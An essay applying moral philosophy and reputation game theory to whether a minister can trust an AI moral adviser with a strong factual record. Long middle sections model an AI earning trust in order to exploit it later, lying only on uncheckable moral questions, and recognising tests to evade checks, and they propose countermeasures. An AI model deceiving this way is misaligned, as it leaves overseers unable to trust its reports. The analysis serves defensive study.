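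Lohmar's further claim that philosophers count as experts assumes that ordinary people answer moral questions at least somewhat better than chance. If most people shared a serious moral bias, more reflection might correct it or might only produce better defences of it. Lohmar relies on the plausibility of his examples here because he has no scored answers.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't support choosing a moral adviser by its factual record. On his account, philosophers have an advantage because they spend a long time on moral questions and expose their views to informed criticism. The minister could reasonably look for signs that an adviser's moral views have survived that kind of scrutiny, but accurate forecasts of crop yields don't show this. Besides, both of her advisers could have studied every published argument about animals and still have settled on 0.01 and 0.5.

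### Cholbi on moral theory and credentials

In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Michael Cholbi (2018) argues that a moral expert must know considerably more than most people about which acts are right and wrong, and that others must have good reason to trust her advice. He thinks both conditions require her to know the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, she must accept it and use it to support what she says.

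This would make a moral adviser harder to choose than a plumber. A householder needs no view about fluid dynamics to trust a plumber, because she can see whether the tap still drips. The minister would have to judge whether her adviser had the right moral theory, and if she could do that, she would hardly need an adviser. The people who need a moral expert are therefore badly placed to recognise one, which philosophers call the credentials problem.

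The philosopher Dien Ho disputes Cholbi's claim that moral knowledge requires moral theory. Ho points out that physicists are experts even though two of their basic theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Moral experts might likewise know a lot about right and wrong without settling on a theory. Cholbi replies that disagreement about theory does little harm in science when the competing theories predict the same observations. In ethics, the nearest thing to an observation is a judgement about a particular case, and people turn to an expert when they are unsure about those judgements.

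He also argues that a scientific theory may be good enough if its predictions come true, but a moral theory has to explain why a judgement is right. If utilitarianism is true, it implies that a doctor may sometimes hasten a dying patient's death at the patient's request, and it also gives the reason, which is the effect on people's welfare.

Cholbi's reply to Ho seems right about the minister, whose two advisers disagree about the case itself. It is less convincing as a claim about all moral knowledge. Particularists deny that general principles can capture morality, and think a wise person can see what a situation requires without them. Cholbi doesn't try to refute this view, but points out that such a person would struggle to show others why they should trust her. The minister would likewise struggle to tell whether to trust an AI that gave good moral advice but couldn't explain it.

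Ho also disputes that people want theory from a moral expert, since they settle many moral disagreements by appealing to judgements they already share. Cholbi agrees that people settle many disagreements this way, but he thinks they look for an expert when shared judgements don't settle the question, and that they then need to know which principles apply and why.

According to Cholbi, laypeople can still distrust an adviser that contradicts itself, can't explain why it treats similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. But Cholbi accepts that supporters of rival theories may do equally well on such tests, and an adviser can be as consistent using 0.01 as using 0.5.

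### What agreement on clear cases rules out

People agree about a lot in ethics, and this agreement offers some check on an adviser. Cholbi himself thinks basic moral knowledge is widespread. Nearly everyone knows there are reasons to keep promises and reasons not to deceive or injure people. If an adviser saw nothing wrong with torturing cats for fun, the minister should dismiss it, however good its forecasts.

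A test on clear cases could be quite good at telling sound advisers from unsound ones. Suppose an adviser with sound moral beliefs gives the agreed answer in 99% of clear cases, and an adviser with unsound beliefs does so in 90%. If the cases are independent, the sound adviser has about a 60% chance of a perfect score on 50 of them, and the unsound adviser has about a 0.5% chance. A minister who was 10% confident that her adviser was sound before the test should be about 93% confident after a perfect score.

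This calculation assumes that an adviser with unsound views on hard questions will also get some easy ones wrong. That may often be true of human advisers, but an AI can learn the agreed answers from human writing and go wrong only where people disagree. A perfect score on the easy questions would therefore be very weak evidence that its views on farm animals are sound.

Clear cases also fit a wide range of weights. Suppose torturing a cat gives someone 1 unit of amusement and causes 1,000 units of suffering. An adviser that adds up harms and benefits will condemn it if the weight it gives animal suffering is above 0.001. Now suppose saving a child is worth 1,000 units but requires causing a dog 100 units of pain. The adviser will approve if its weight is below 10. Any weight between 0.001 and 10 therefore gives the right answer in both cases, and the weights of both the minister's advisers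 are well within that range.

To tell the two advisers apart, the minister needs a case where the suffering is between 2 and 100 times the benefit. A dogfight might be one. If it gives the spectators 1 unit of pleasure for every 20 units of suffering, the low-weight adviser calculates a net benefit (+0.8) and the high-weight adviser a net harm (−9). Most people would condemn the fight, which seems to count against the low weight. But many of them also eat meat from farms where the ratio may be no better. The low-weight adviser could reply that they object to enjoying an animal's pain, and that this objection doesn't apply to farming. That might be right. The minister would have to decide what a judgement about dogfights implies about farms, and people who agree about dogfights disagree about that.

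### Carlsmith on capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes this kind of extension as a large part of philosophy. People have firm intuitions about familiar cases and are less sure about unfamiliar ones. They propose general principles, compare them with their intuitions, and revise one or the other until the two fit together. An AI has to do something similar when it meets situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, wants AIs to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He calls this human-like philosophy.

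Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at this kind of philosophy, and the disposition if it actually reasons that way when it forms its own views and decides what to do. He expects capability to come eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything will by definition be better at this too. Getting the AI to use that capability is harder. A superintelligent AI might know exactly how people would extend their moral ideas to a new case and still extend its own differently.

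A good factual record is some evidence of capability, because working out what people would conclude on reflection partly requires predicting them. It is much weaker evidence of disposition. Each of the minister's advisers might be able to write out, on request, how she would reason from dogfights to farms if she had a year to think. The low-weight adviser might still form its own view by a method she would reject, and then honestly report that view.

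Carlsmith also explains why moral reasoning may be harder to evaluate than other reasoning that people can't test immediately. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the effects of a cage ban in 2046, but the ministry can score the same adviser on shorter forecasts, or on older ones whose results are already known. These substitutes work because we eventually learn whether a forecast was right, which Carlsmith argues never happens with moral claims. We can find out how moral opinion changed and where people came to agree, but they may have agreed on the wrong answer, so he finds consensus "much less like 'ground truth'".

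Carlsmith thinks the right way to extend moral concepts may also be particular to humans. He doubts, for example, that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People may still care which way an AI chooses, because one of them is theirs, even if they couldn't describe it. Teaching an AI to do ethics would then be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture.

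This raises a difficulty for Shulman's proposal to select rules of reasoning by their success on checkable questions. Carlsmith suggests that even aliens might converge with us on how to judge whether a new technology is safe, because they could check their judgements against what happens, as we can. Shulman's method would therefore favour the rules that any good forecaster needs, human or alien. If moral reasoning also depends on habits that only humans have, those habits won't improve scores on checkable questions, and the selection could easily discard them.

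How serious this problem is depends on how much of ethics is peculiar to people, and Carlsmith is unsure about that. He thinks a lot of philosophy may be clear reasoning plus habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simple theories. To that extent, a record on checkable questions would be relevant. He also doesn't think AIs have to reason exactly as people do, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters. But small differences matter more in unusual cases that call for fine judgement, which are the cases where people most want advice.

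The concept of honesty may itself need extending in this way. The minister's staff have seen the adviser answer plain questions, where it is obvious what counts as honest. A much more capable adviser might be able to predict what the minister would believe after reading each of a thousand true briefings. It would then have to decide which of them was honest, and Carlsmith thinks ordinary human practice gives little guidance on such questions. The minister's three-year record of the adviser would show that it was honest in familiar situations, but not how it would apply the concept of honesty in this one.

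### What it would mean to be right about animals

Philosophers also dispute what moral claims are, and the answer affects whether either adviser can be right about the weight. Prabhpal Singh defines moral realists as those who believe that moral claims can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. If realists are right, at most one of the minister's advisers has the correct weight. An accurate moral adviser would then have beliefs that match the moral facts, just as an accurate forecaster's beliefs match the weather.

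The minister could then infer from an honesty record that the adviser was telling her what it believed the moral facts to be, but its ability to judge them would still be untested. Because the two advisers are honest, she would also learn from their disagreement that at least one of them was mistaken. Two advisers that had learned to tell ministers what they wanted to hear might have agreed, and she would not have discovered the mistake.

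If moral questions have right answers, as realists hold, some people are probably better than others at finding them, so there could be moral experts. This makes it harder for realists to explain why people find it so strange to treat anyone as a moral expert the way they treat physicists as experts on physics. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, favours one solution but is more concerned to show how hard the puzzle is.

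Other philosophers deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Expressivists think that a moral claim expresses an attitude or a plan. On this view, an adviser that gives animal suffering a weight of 0.5 is committing itself to treating animals in a certain way, not reporting a discovery. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that no such facts exist. On either view, there is no independent moral fact about the weight for the advisers to get right or wrong. The contrast with realism is less sharp than it sounds, because modern expressivists, as McGrath points out, work hard to make sense of talk about moral truth.

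Honesty would still be useful to the minister. If the high-weight adviser sincerely reports its standard, she can work out what it is likely to recommend about fishing or pest control and decide whether she wants an adviser with those commitments, much as a voter does with an honest candidate. And if an honest adviser believes that there are no moral facts, it will not present the weight it assigns as a discovery.

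Some views instead tie moral truth to people's attitudes. According to a simple relativist, the right policy for the minister depends on her current values. She could check much of what the adviser said about those values by asking herself, but the adviser could do little to correct her. A more demanding view ties moral truth to what people would value if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully and without bias. The advisers' weights would then be competing claims about what people would value after such reflection. If the minister would settle on a weight of 0.3, the policy would be worth −20 to her, so the high-weight adviser would have given the right verdict even though its weight was too high.

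Factual skill matters more on this view than on the others, because what people would think after reflection is a fact about people. That fact may be partly testable. The ministry could ask 200 citizens to spend a month studying animal farming and hearing from all sides. Beforehand, each adviser would state the probability that most of them would end up with a weight above 0.1. Suppose the low-weight adviser said 20%, the high-weight adviser said 80%, and most of the citizens did. The advisers' Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.04. One result is weak evidence, but the ministry could repeat the exercise with other groups and other questions, and the two advisers' records would start to differ.

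Two hundred citizens after a month are still far from ideal reflection. Someone also has to decide what ideal reflection involves, such as whether visiting a slaughterhouse informs people or biases them, and that decision is partly moral. As Carlsmith acknowledges, different people may reach different conclusions however long they reflect, so a good forecast about the citizens might not hold for the minister. If an adviser tells her that she would agree with it after thinking for longer, she can test the claim only as far as she has time to think, and beyond that she depends on the adviser's honesty as well as its skill.

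The advisers could also influence the result. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows people will answer a question differently depending on how it explains the question. An adviser that helped to write the citizens' reading list could make its own forecast come true. The ministry could prevent this by keeping both advisers out of the exercise, since people can read the studies on caged hens for themselves. It could not do so if people needed an AI to explain the question to them.

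## The case that a good record may be built in order to be exploited

The low-weight and high-weight advisers disagreed about animals, but each told the minister what it believed. Another adviser might earn an equally good record by answering her questions about crop yields truthfully so that she will later trust it and adopt a policy she would reject if she understood it. Fraudsters do the same when they repay several small loans promptly and then disappear with a large one.

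Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this problem mathematically. Someone needs information from an adviser that may be a friend, which wants her to decide well, or an enemy, which wants her to decide badly. She can't check an answer before she acts on it, but she finds out afterwards whether it was true. The adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions. An enemy that always lied would quickly lose its influence, so it has a reason to give accurate and useful information for a while before using her trust to mislead her.

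### Why an enemy tells the truth at first

A two-decision case, much simpler than Sobel's model, illustrates the reasoning. The enemy gains a decision's stakes if the minister acts on a false answer, loses the same amount if she acts on a true one, and gets nothing if she ignores the answer. The first decision has stakes of 1 and the second has stakes of 10. An enemy that lies on the first decision gains 1, and the minister ignores it from then on. An enemy that tells the truth first and then lies loses 1 and gains 10, for a net gain of 9. As long as the minister will act on its second answer, the enemy does better by waiting to lie whenever the second decision's stakes are more than twice the first's.

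How much the minister learns from a true first answer depends on how much she already trusted the adviser. If she was 70% sure that it was a friend, she would act on its second answer anyway. An enemy can count on that, so it tells the truth first, as a friend would. She therefore learns nothing from the true answer and should still be 70% sure.

If the minister starts out only 30% sure that the adviser is a friend, an enemy who tells the truth first can't count on her believing the second answer. Any enemy will lie in that answer, so she needs to be at least 50% sure before she acts on it. If enemies always told the truth first, a true answer would leave her at 30%, and they would gain nothing from it. If they never did, a true answer would prove that the adviser was a friend, and an enemy could exploit that. In the stable outcome, enemies tell the truth first three times in seven. A true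 answer then raises her confidence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%, because most enemies would have lied, and she acts on the second answer one time in five. A more trusting minister learns less from the same clean record because enemies have more reason to produce one for her.

### Mistakes, temptation and self-censorship

In Sobel's model the adviser knows the truth, so a single false answer exposes an enemy. But real advisers also make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to people such as financial gurus, who have imperfect private information and can profit from moving a price. It found that an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

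The ministry could easily miss a few lies among its adviser's forecasts. Suppose an honest adviser gets 20% of its forecasts wrong, while an opportunist gets 30% wrong because it slips in some lies. If the minister is 80% sure that her adviser is honest, and three of its next ten forecasts turn out false, she should still be about 75% sure, which is hardly a reason to dismiss it. With a longer record, in which 90 of 300 forecasts were false, her confidence should fall below 0.1%. An opportunist would have to lie less often, or save its lies for subjects where she expects mistakes, to avoid detection for that long.

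Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumes that some advisers always tell the truth and that the others imitate them. Pei (2019), in *Trust and Betrayals*, thinks it more realistic that everyone is tempted, only to different degrees. In Pei's model, a seller promises a series of buyers to make an effort, and each buyer decides whether to trust the promise after seeing how the seller treated earlier buyers. If a buyer loses three times as much from a broken promise as they gain from a kept one, they should trust any seller who keeps at least three promises in four, so a seller can break some promises and still keep its customers. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, sellers who find effort a burden build up a reputation, exploit it, and rebuild it, sometimes repeatedly. When sellers are doing as well as they can, even one for whom effort is no burden doesn't behave the same way every time.

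This seems closer to what researchers have seen in AI models than a division into friends and enemies does. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mythos 5.1 were honest in some conditions and not in others, depending partly on how much harm they predicted. If models differ in how much it takes to make them lie, the minister needs to know how much it would take with her adviser, and routine questions won't show her that.

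Morris (1997) questions the other half of Sobel's assumption, that a friend always tells the truth. He imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue happens to match what many racists recommend. If she gives it, the policymaker will become more suspicious of her, even if she later proves right, and will pay less attention to her future advice. She may therefore lie for the policymaker's own good. In Morris's model, a friendly adviser can be truthful when the current decision is important enough. When the decision matters too little compared with her reputation, the policymaker learns nothing from what either kind of adviser says.

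A well-meaning AI could face the same choice about farm animals. If it honestly said that it gives their suffering great weight, the minister might suspect that activists had tampered with it and ignore its warnings about cattle disease. It could protect its influence by giving her a more conventional answer. Its factual record would still be excellent, so checking that record would not reveal that it had misled her about its moral views.

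In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study promises about future actions rather than reports about the world, partly because such reports can be hard to verify even afterwards. Their honest type keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunist keeps its word only when that suits it. Customers see only whether a firm has kept its promises so far. They know that some actions are occasionally impossible for the firm, and the firm usually knows in advance which ones. Under these conditions, a patient firm of either type can do about as well as if it could commit to its best course of action. Years of kept promises are therefore compatible with opportunism. The customers still get what the firm promised, but the minister has no later delivery to inspect when the question is a moral one.

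### What a lie costs the adviser

Another simplified illustration shows why checking matters so much. An adviser earns 1 in each period when it is honest and the minister trusts it. It values each period's earnings at 95% of the previous period's, so its discount factor is 0.95. If it loses her trust for good, it gives up 0.95 next period, 0.95² the period after, and so on, for a total of 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.

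If the minister always catches a lie, the adviser benefits from lying only if it gains more than 19 on top of the 1 that honesty would have earned in that period. If she catches one lie in ten, the expected loss is a tenth as large, so the gain need only exceed 1.9. In general, the gain must exceed 19 times the chance that she catches the lie. If that chance is one in a hundred, a gain of 0.2 is enough.

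When detection is this weak, an adviser can also lie more than once. If a lie gains 5 in every period and the minister catches one in ten, an adviser that always lies can expect to tell about ten lies before she stops trusting it. Always lying is worth 6 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 41, to the adviser, compared with 20 for permanent honesty.

How much the adviser loses by losing the minister's trust also depends on how long it expects to keep its position. The discount factor can represent the chance that the relationship continues, and developers replace AI models often. If each period has a 50% chance of being the adviser's last, it loses only 1 when it loses credibility, so it has much less reason to protect its reputation. However, it also has less reason to build a reputation to exploit later. A model that cares whether its successor inherits her trust would behave more like an adviser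 that expects to stay.

### Waiting for a better moment

Even when the adviser would gain by lying today, it may gain more by waiting. Suppose one lie would gain it 25 now, another would gain it 100 in ten periods, and the minister would catch either. Lying now brings in 26, including the 1 it would have earned anyway. Waiting brings in ten periods of earnings from honest advice, worth about 8, and then a lie worth about 60 after discounting. If the larger opportunity were 60 periods away, waiting would be worth only about 24, so the adviser would lie now.

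This kind of betrayal is frightening because the minister's file would look best just before it happened. It is also hard for the adviser to carry out, because it must care about something beyond the current conversation, recognise the right moment and keep behaving well until then.

The minister can make waiting less attractive to an enemy by raising the stakes slowly. In the illustration, if a lie would gain 100 now, waiting one more period is worthwhile only if the gain will then be above about 104. If she gives the adviser responsibility in small steps, an enemy has reason to lie early, when it can do less damage, provided a lie is already worthwhile at that level. A sudden promotion, such as from forecasting egg prices to drafting national policy, gives it a strong reason to wait.

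*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found a similar advantage in starting small when the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and rise just fast enough to leave a biased receiver indifferent between acting on its bias now and waiting. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. But when the conflict is small, starting big can be better for the sender, so gradual promotion isn't always the best policy.

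### Lying only where nobody can check

An enemy that wants to change the minister's moral views doesn't have to wait. Her chance of catching a lie about a pure moral question by comparing the answer with the truth is zero, and 19 times zero is still zero, so any gain makes the lie worthwhile from the first day. The adviser can keep earning her trust by telling her the truth about crop yields, while misleading her about the moral weight of pigs for as long as she keeps asking.

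This is domain-specific deception, and the usual defences against a delayed betrayal do little about it. Raising the stakes slowly doesn't expose it, because the adviser already lies undetected when the stakes are low. A longer record doesn't help either, as a calculation with three kinds of adviser shows.

Before checking anything, the minister gives a probability of 0.6 to an adviser that is honest everywhere and 0.2 to one that is honest only where people can check. The remaining 0.2 goes to a careless liar, which gives false answers to 10% of checked questions. She then checks 50 answers and finds nothing wrong. Both the honest adviser and the selective deceiver would certainly have passed. The careless liar had only a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of passing, or about 0.5%. Her probability that the adviser is honest on moral questions should therefore be

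0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.75.

The record has raised her estimate from 0.6 to about 0.75, but only by ruling out the careless liar. Fifty clean checks are enough to do that almost completely, so her estimate would still be 0.75 after 5,000.

This ceiling is the initial probability of general honesty divided by the sum of that probability and the initial probability of selective deception. If the minister had given the selective deceiver 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the careless liar the rest, the ceiling would be about 0.97. So she most needs a good initial estimate of how likely selective deception is, and she can't improve that estimate by checking more answers of the same kind. Even then, 0.75 is the probability that the adviser says what it believes about pigs, and that belief may be unsound.

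### Checks that the adviser doesn't expect

A selective deceiver has to judge which answers people will check, and it may misjudge. Suppose it takes 2% of the checked questions for ones that nobody will check, and lies on all of them. It now has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 checks, or about 13%. If the adviser does pass, the minister's confidence that it is honest everywhere should be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.13), or about 0.96. (The careless liar's chance of passing 100 checks is too small to matter.)

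The improvement depends on how often the deceiver lies when it expects not to be caught. If it lied on only one in ten of the questions that it misjudged, it would be caught on 0.2% of checks instead of 2%. A hundred clean checks would then raise the minister's confidence only to about 0.79.

She could learn much more from a few checks that the adviser would find hard to foresee. Her staff might ask what an unpublished study found about caged hens when the ministry already has the results, or ask about a private meeting at which someone took notes. If the deceiver mistook half of these questions for uncheckable ones and lied on those, ten honest answers on top of the first 50 would raise her confidence above 0.99. A thousand more questions about the wording of statutes, which anyone can look up, might not raise it at all. The ministry should therefore choose some of its checks at random and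 not let the adviser learn which answers it has checked.

Unexpected checks expose an adviser whose rule is to lie whenever nobody will find out, but not one whose rule is to lie about the moral status of animals. An adviser could mistake a question about an unpublished study for an uncheckable one, but it wouldn't mistake it for a question about how much a pig's pain matters. An adviser that chose its lies by subject would therefore pass every factual check without having to guess which answers would be checked, and the minister's ceiling would go back to 0.75.

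Moral questions that partly depend on checkable facts may give her some help. An adviser trying to lower her concern for animals will often have reason to understate both how much hens suffer from broken bones and how much that suffering matters, and her staff can check the first claim. If it misleads her only about the second, it gives up many of its most persuasive arguments. So honesty about checkable facts close to the moral question is probably better evidence than honesty about crop yields, though it still can't rule out a careful deceiver.

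### Whether AI models have the aims this requires

Sobel's enemy knows what it wants and plans ahead to get it. It's far from obvious that a language model does either. The model may have no memory of earlier conversations with the ministry, and no stake in whether the minister trusts it next year. The examples of Sonnet 3.7 and Mythos 5.1 don't show a model working to build a reputation over many separate conversations.

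A lack of memory is less reassuring than it sounds, because copies of one model share the same learned tendencies. Each copy could tell the truth about crops and mislead people about pigs without knowing what the others had said. The copies could also betray people's trust later, if they all tended to lie only when the stakes were very high. They would need to recognise when the stakes were that high, but none would need to remember building up the record.

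Selective deception could even arise without any plan. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. If raters mark down false statements about crop yields but reward moral answers they find agreeable, training will favour a model that is careful about facts but flatters people about their values. Such a model might tell each minister what she wanted to hear about animals, even though it had nothing to gain from her policy. This would be the pattern in the Bayesian calculation.

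The initial probability of selective deception should not be set low just because today's models seem unlikely to be schemers. Experimenters have trained models to deceive on chosen subjects, so models can clearly behave this way, though these experiments don't show how often they do so when nobody intends it. The case that a model has spent three years preparing for one betrayal looks much weaker, because the model would need stable long-term aims as well as the ability to hide them.

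The minister also has an important advantage if the adviser is an AI rather than a human. A human enemy in Sobel's model faces each decision once, but testers can copy an AI, give the copies the same question in a thousand different settings and compare the answers. If its moral advice depended on who seemed to be asking or how important the decision seemed, they might notice, even without knowing the right answer. They could also stage the high-stakes moment it was waiting for, as long as it didn't realise the moment was staged.

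### What happens when a model recognises tests

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected a test. In the Bayesian calculation, a deceiver that recognises checks better will misjudge fewer of them, so the minister needs a longer clean record. To be 95% sure that her adviser is honest everywhere, she needs 92 clean checks if a deceiver would misjudge 2% of checks, 369 if it would misjudge 0.5%, and about 1,850 if it would misjudge 0.1%.

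These numbers are less discouraging than they might seem, because the ministry already has several thousand checked answers and a deceiver would need to be extremely good at spotting checks to pass them all. But the calculation assumes that the deceiver's misjudgements are independent. If it can recognise every routine query from the ministry's staff, thousands of those answers give the minister no information about it, and only its answers to unusual queries do.

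An adviser may also behave better if it suspects it is being tested. A deceiver that mistook half of its real conversations for tests would be honest in those conversations. The minister gains most if the adviser can't tell her tests from her ordinary work, because it would then risk exposure every time it lied. This only deters lies that a test could expose.

A model that says it suspects a test would not necessarily have behaved differently without that suspicion. An honest model may notice that a scenario is artificial and say so, while a deceptive one would have reason to keep quiet. A tester who counted only stated suspicions could therefore rate the more honest model as the greater risk.

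### The developer as the strategic party

The theory fits a company better than a language model. A developer has long-term aims, earns money as long as customers trust it, and remembers what it has told them. It might favour certain moral answers because its large customers sell meat, because its owners have strong political views, or because a government can make trouble for it. It could earn the ministry's trust with several years of excellent forecasts and then release an update that gives animals less weight, in which case the minister's record would cover only the old version.

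If the developer did this by changing what the model believes, the model would sincerely report a weight of 0.01, so MASK and similar honesty tests would detect no problem. The developer would be deceiving the ministry through its choice of those beliefs and what it said about them. The minister could be right that the model is sincere and still be exploited by a developer who planned to use that trust.

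A company that supplies the service to the ministry might be able to exploit the model's good record without retraining it. Mythos 5.1 became more willing to write falsehoods when the system prompt steered it that way, so whoever writes the system prompt may also be able to influence the model's moral advice. The ministry should ask who can change the system prompt and whether anyone would tell it about a change.

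A developer usually has more to lose than a single adviser. If journalists or former employees revealed that it had skewed moral advice for a client, it could lose customers who had never asked about animals. In the illustration, this would raise the loss from a lie far above 19. The chance of exposure is also above zero, because employees have to write the training instructions and may keep copies. Outsiders can find emailed orders to change a moral claim even though they can't check whether the claim is true.

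Developers can also make promises that others can check, as in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues. A developer could promise to publish the moral principles it trains into a model, to give every customer the same moral advice, or to take no money from anyone with an interest in the answer. An auditor with enough access could check whether it kept these promises. But some broken promises will be innocent, and a ministry that treated every one as proof of bad faith would sometimes dismiss an honest developer. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but in 1992 losses at its recently acquired foreign businesses wiped out the surplus.

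In an earlier version of the model, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) describe an equilibrium in which customers take a promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is an opportunist. Even an honest firm then promises only low quality, keeps its word, and earns nothing from its honesty. Customers might also distrust a developer that advertised its moral neutrality, although it could respond with outside audits.

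The developer's attitude to those audits may change as customers come to trust it. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, modeled an expert who diagnoses a problem and then sells the treatment. An opportunistic expert with a weak reputation wants customers to have good information about past sales, because this helps him improve his reputation faster. Once his reputation passes a threshold, he starts to recommend unnecessary treatments and prefers weaker monitoring. The threshold can be low. Suppose 60% of customers don't need the treatment, and a customer loses as much from an unnecessary treatment as she gains from a necessary one. A customer who sees the expert only once will then follow his recommendation if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that he is honest. So a developer's openness to outside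 scrutiny when it was small doesn't show that it will be open to scrutiny later. The ministry would be wise to write audits into its contract while the developer still needs its business.

### How markets deal with quality that buyers never learn

Economists call something an experience good if buyers learn its quality only after using it, and a credence good if they may never learn it. Özyurt traces the idea of a credence good to Darby and Karni in 1973. The adviser's forecasts of crop yields are experience goods, and its answers to pure moral questions are credence goods. Repairs and medical treatment often fall between the two, since a patient can tell that she feels better but not whether she needed the operation.

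Experts in such markets often exploit their customers. In a field experiment on car repairs that Özyurt cites, mechanics made unnecessary repairs in 27% of cases and left serious problems unfixed in 77%. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. American estate agents kept their own homes on the market about 9.5 days longer than clients' comparable homes and sold them for about 3.7% more.

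Researchers could measure this without relying on what the customers knew, because an experimenter can find out beforehand what is wrong with a car. Nobody can find out in advance how much a pig's pain matters. The studies of doctors and estate agents suggest a more useful method for moral advice, comparing what experts advise with what they choose for themselves. If an AI tells the minister that animal suffering hardly matters, but avoids causing it at some cost when it manages a farm on its own, she has reason to doubt that it told her what it believed. The ministry could also compare the advice a developer's own staff get with the advice its customers get.

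Customers often protect themselves by getting a second opinion, and in some of the economic models that Özyurt surveys, this can eliminate cheating. It works for car repairs partly because two honest mechanics should agree on whether a clutch is worn out. If they disagree, the customer knows something is wrong. Two honest moral advisers may disagree about animals, as the minister's did, so disagreement doesn't show her that either is lying. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because both advisers may come from developers with the same customers. A second adviser with different interests is still worth having, since it can raise objections that the first left out.

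Customers can also share their experiences. In Özyurt's model, where customers find out what a treatment was worth to them, an expert who sees each customer once can exploit them less than one who has the same customer for years. A long-standing customer may accept some deception now in return for honesty later, as long as she is no worse off than she would be without the expert, but a one-time customer has no reason to. A ministry that has relied on one adviser for three years resembles the long-standing customer. Reviews from other ministries could warn it only about faults that somebody had noticed, and a review of moral advice might show mainly that the reviewer liked the answer.

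When buyers can't easily verify an adviser's claims, another solution is to remove the adviser's interest in misleading them. Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need to restrict trading by insiders, so that people with private information have less to gain from distorting it. The ministry could likewise refuse moral advice about farming from any developer that sells to meat companies or takes money from animal charities. This would lower the initial probability of selective deception, which no number of clean checks can do. It would not help if the model had acquired a bias, or an aim of its own, that its developer didn't know about.

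## The case against deferring on moral questions, and what people do in practice

Suppose the minister knows that her adviser is as honest about pigs as it is about crop yields, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its moral judgement is better than hers. It tells her that a unit of animal suffering should cancel half a unit of human benefit. Many philosophers think something would still be wrong if she adopted this belief on its advice alone.

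Almost nobody minds deference on non-moral questions. In an example from Davia and Palmira's *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (2015), Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes the answer, Estonia. John asks someone he considers a moral expert about eating meat, and believes it is permissible only because she says so. Luc has behaved sensibly, but John's behaviour seems suspicious. Disagreement about meat doesn't fully explain the difference, because it would also be very strange to believe that torturing babies is wrong, which nobody disputes, only because a friend said so.

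### Understanding why something is wrong

The philosopher Alison Hills, a leading critic of moral deference, thinks that people who defer miss out on moral understanding. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* (Lewis, 2020) discusses her example of Eleanor, who accepts a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor's belief may well be true, but if someone asks her why eating meat is wrong, she can only say that her friend told her. She can't work out whether the same objection applies to eggs, or to animals that lived well and died without pain.

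The minister needs understanding even more than Eleanor does, because she has to defend her policy to people who will lose money because of it. She will also face questions about fishing and pest control that she hasn't yet put to the adviser. She could ask it each time, but then she would only be announcing its decisions. McGrath makes the related point that we admire people who do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who defers doesn't know those reasons.

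The minister can still take advice by listening to the adviser's reasons and accepting its conclusion because she sees that they support it. The adviser's record gives her reason to spend time on its arguments and trust the facts in them, but she must see for herself why the conclusion follows.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) argue in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that when people judge the reasons for themselves, it doesn't matter whether the source cares about the truth, because a good reason is still good when a liar gives it. This argument seems hasty when the adviser is persuasive enough to make a bad reason look good.

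Deference also seems harmless in some ordinary cases. Lewis's paper includes one from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, in which Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family has offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Few people would object, perhaps because the couple are too close to the question to judge it well.

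### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira doubt that a lack of understanding explains what is wrong with deference. They imagine someone who must make a moral decision and knows that a neurosurgeon will afterwards erase every memory of how she made it. She will have no lasting understanding whether she defers or not, yet deferring still seems wrong to them. It also seems wrong to them when someone will later come to understand the question by discussing it with a panel of excellent philosophers. The panel example is not very convincing, because deferring for a day seems fairly innocent if you will understand the answer tomorrow. Davia and Palmira acknowledge that intuitions about far-fetched cases are unreliable.

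Their further argument relies less on strange cases. If people have a duty to understand morality for themselves, it is probably like the duty to develop one's talents, which nobody has to fulfil at every opportunity. Someone who has spent her life on moral philosophy has surely done enough to fulfil it, so the duty can't explain why her deferring once would seem suspicious.

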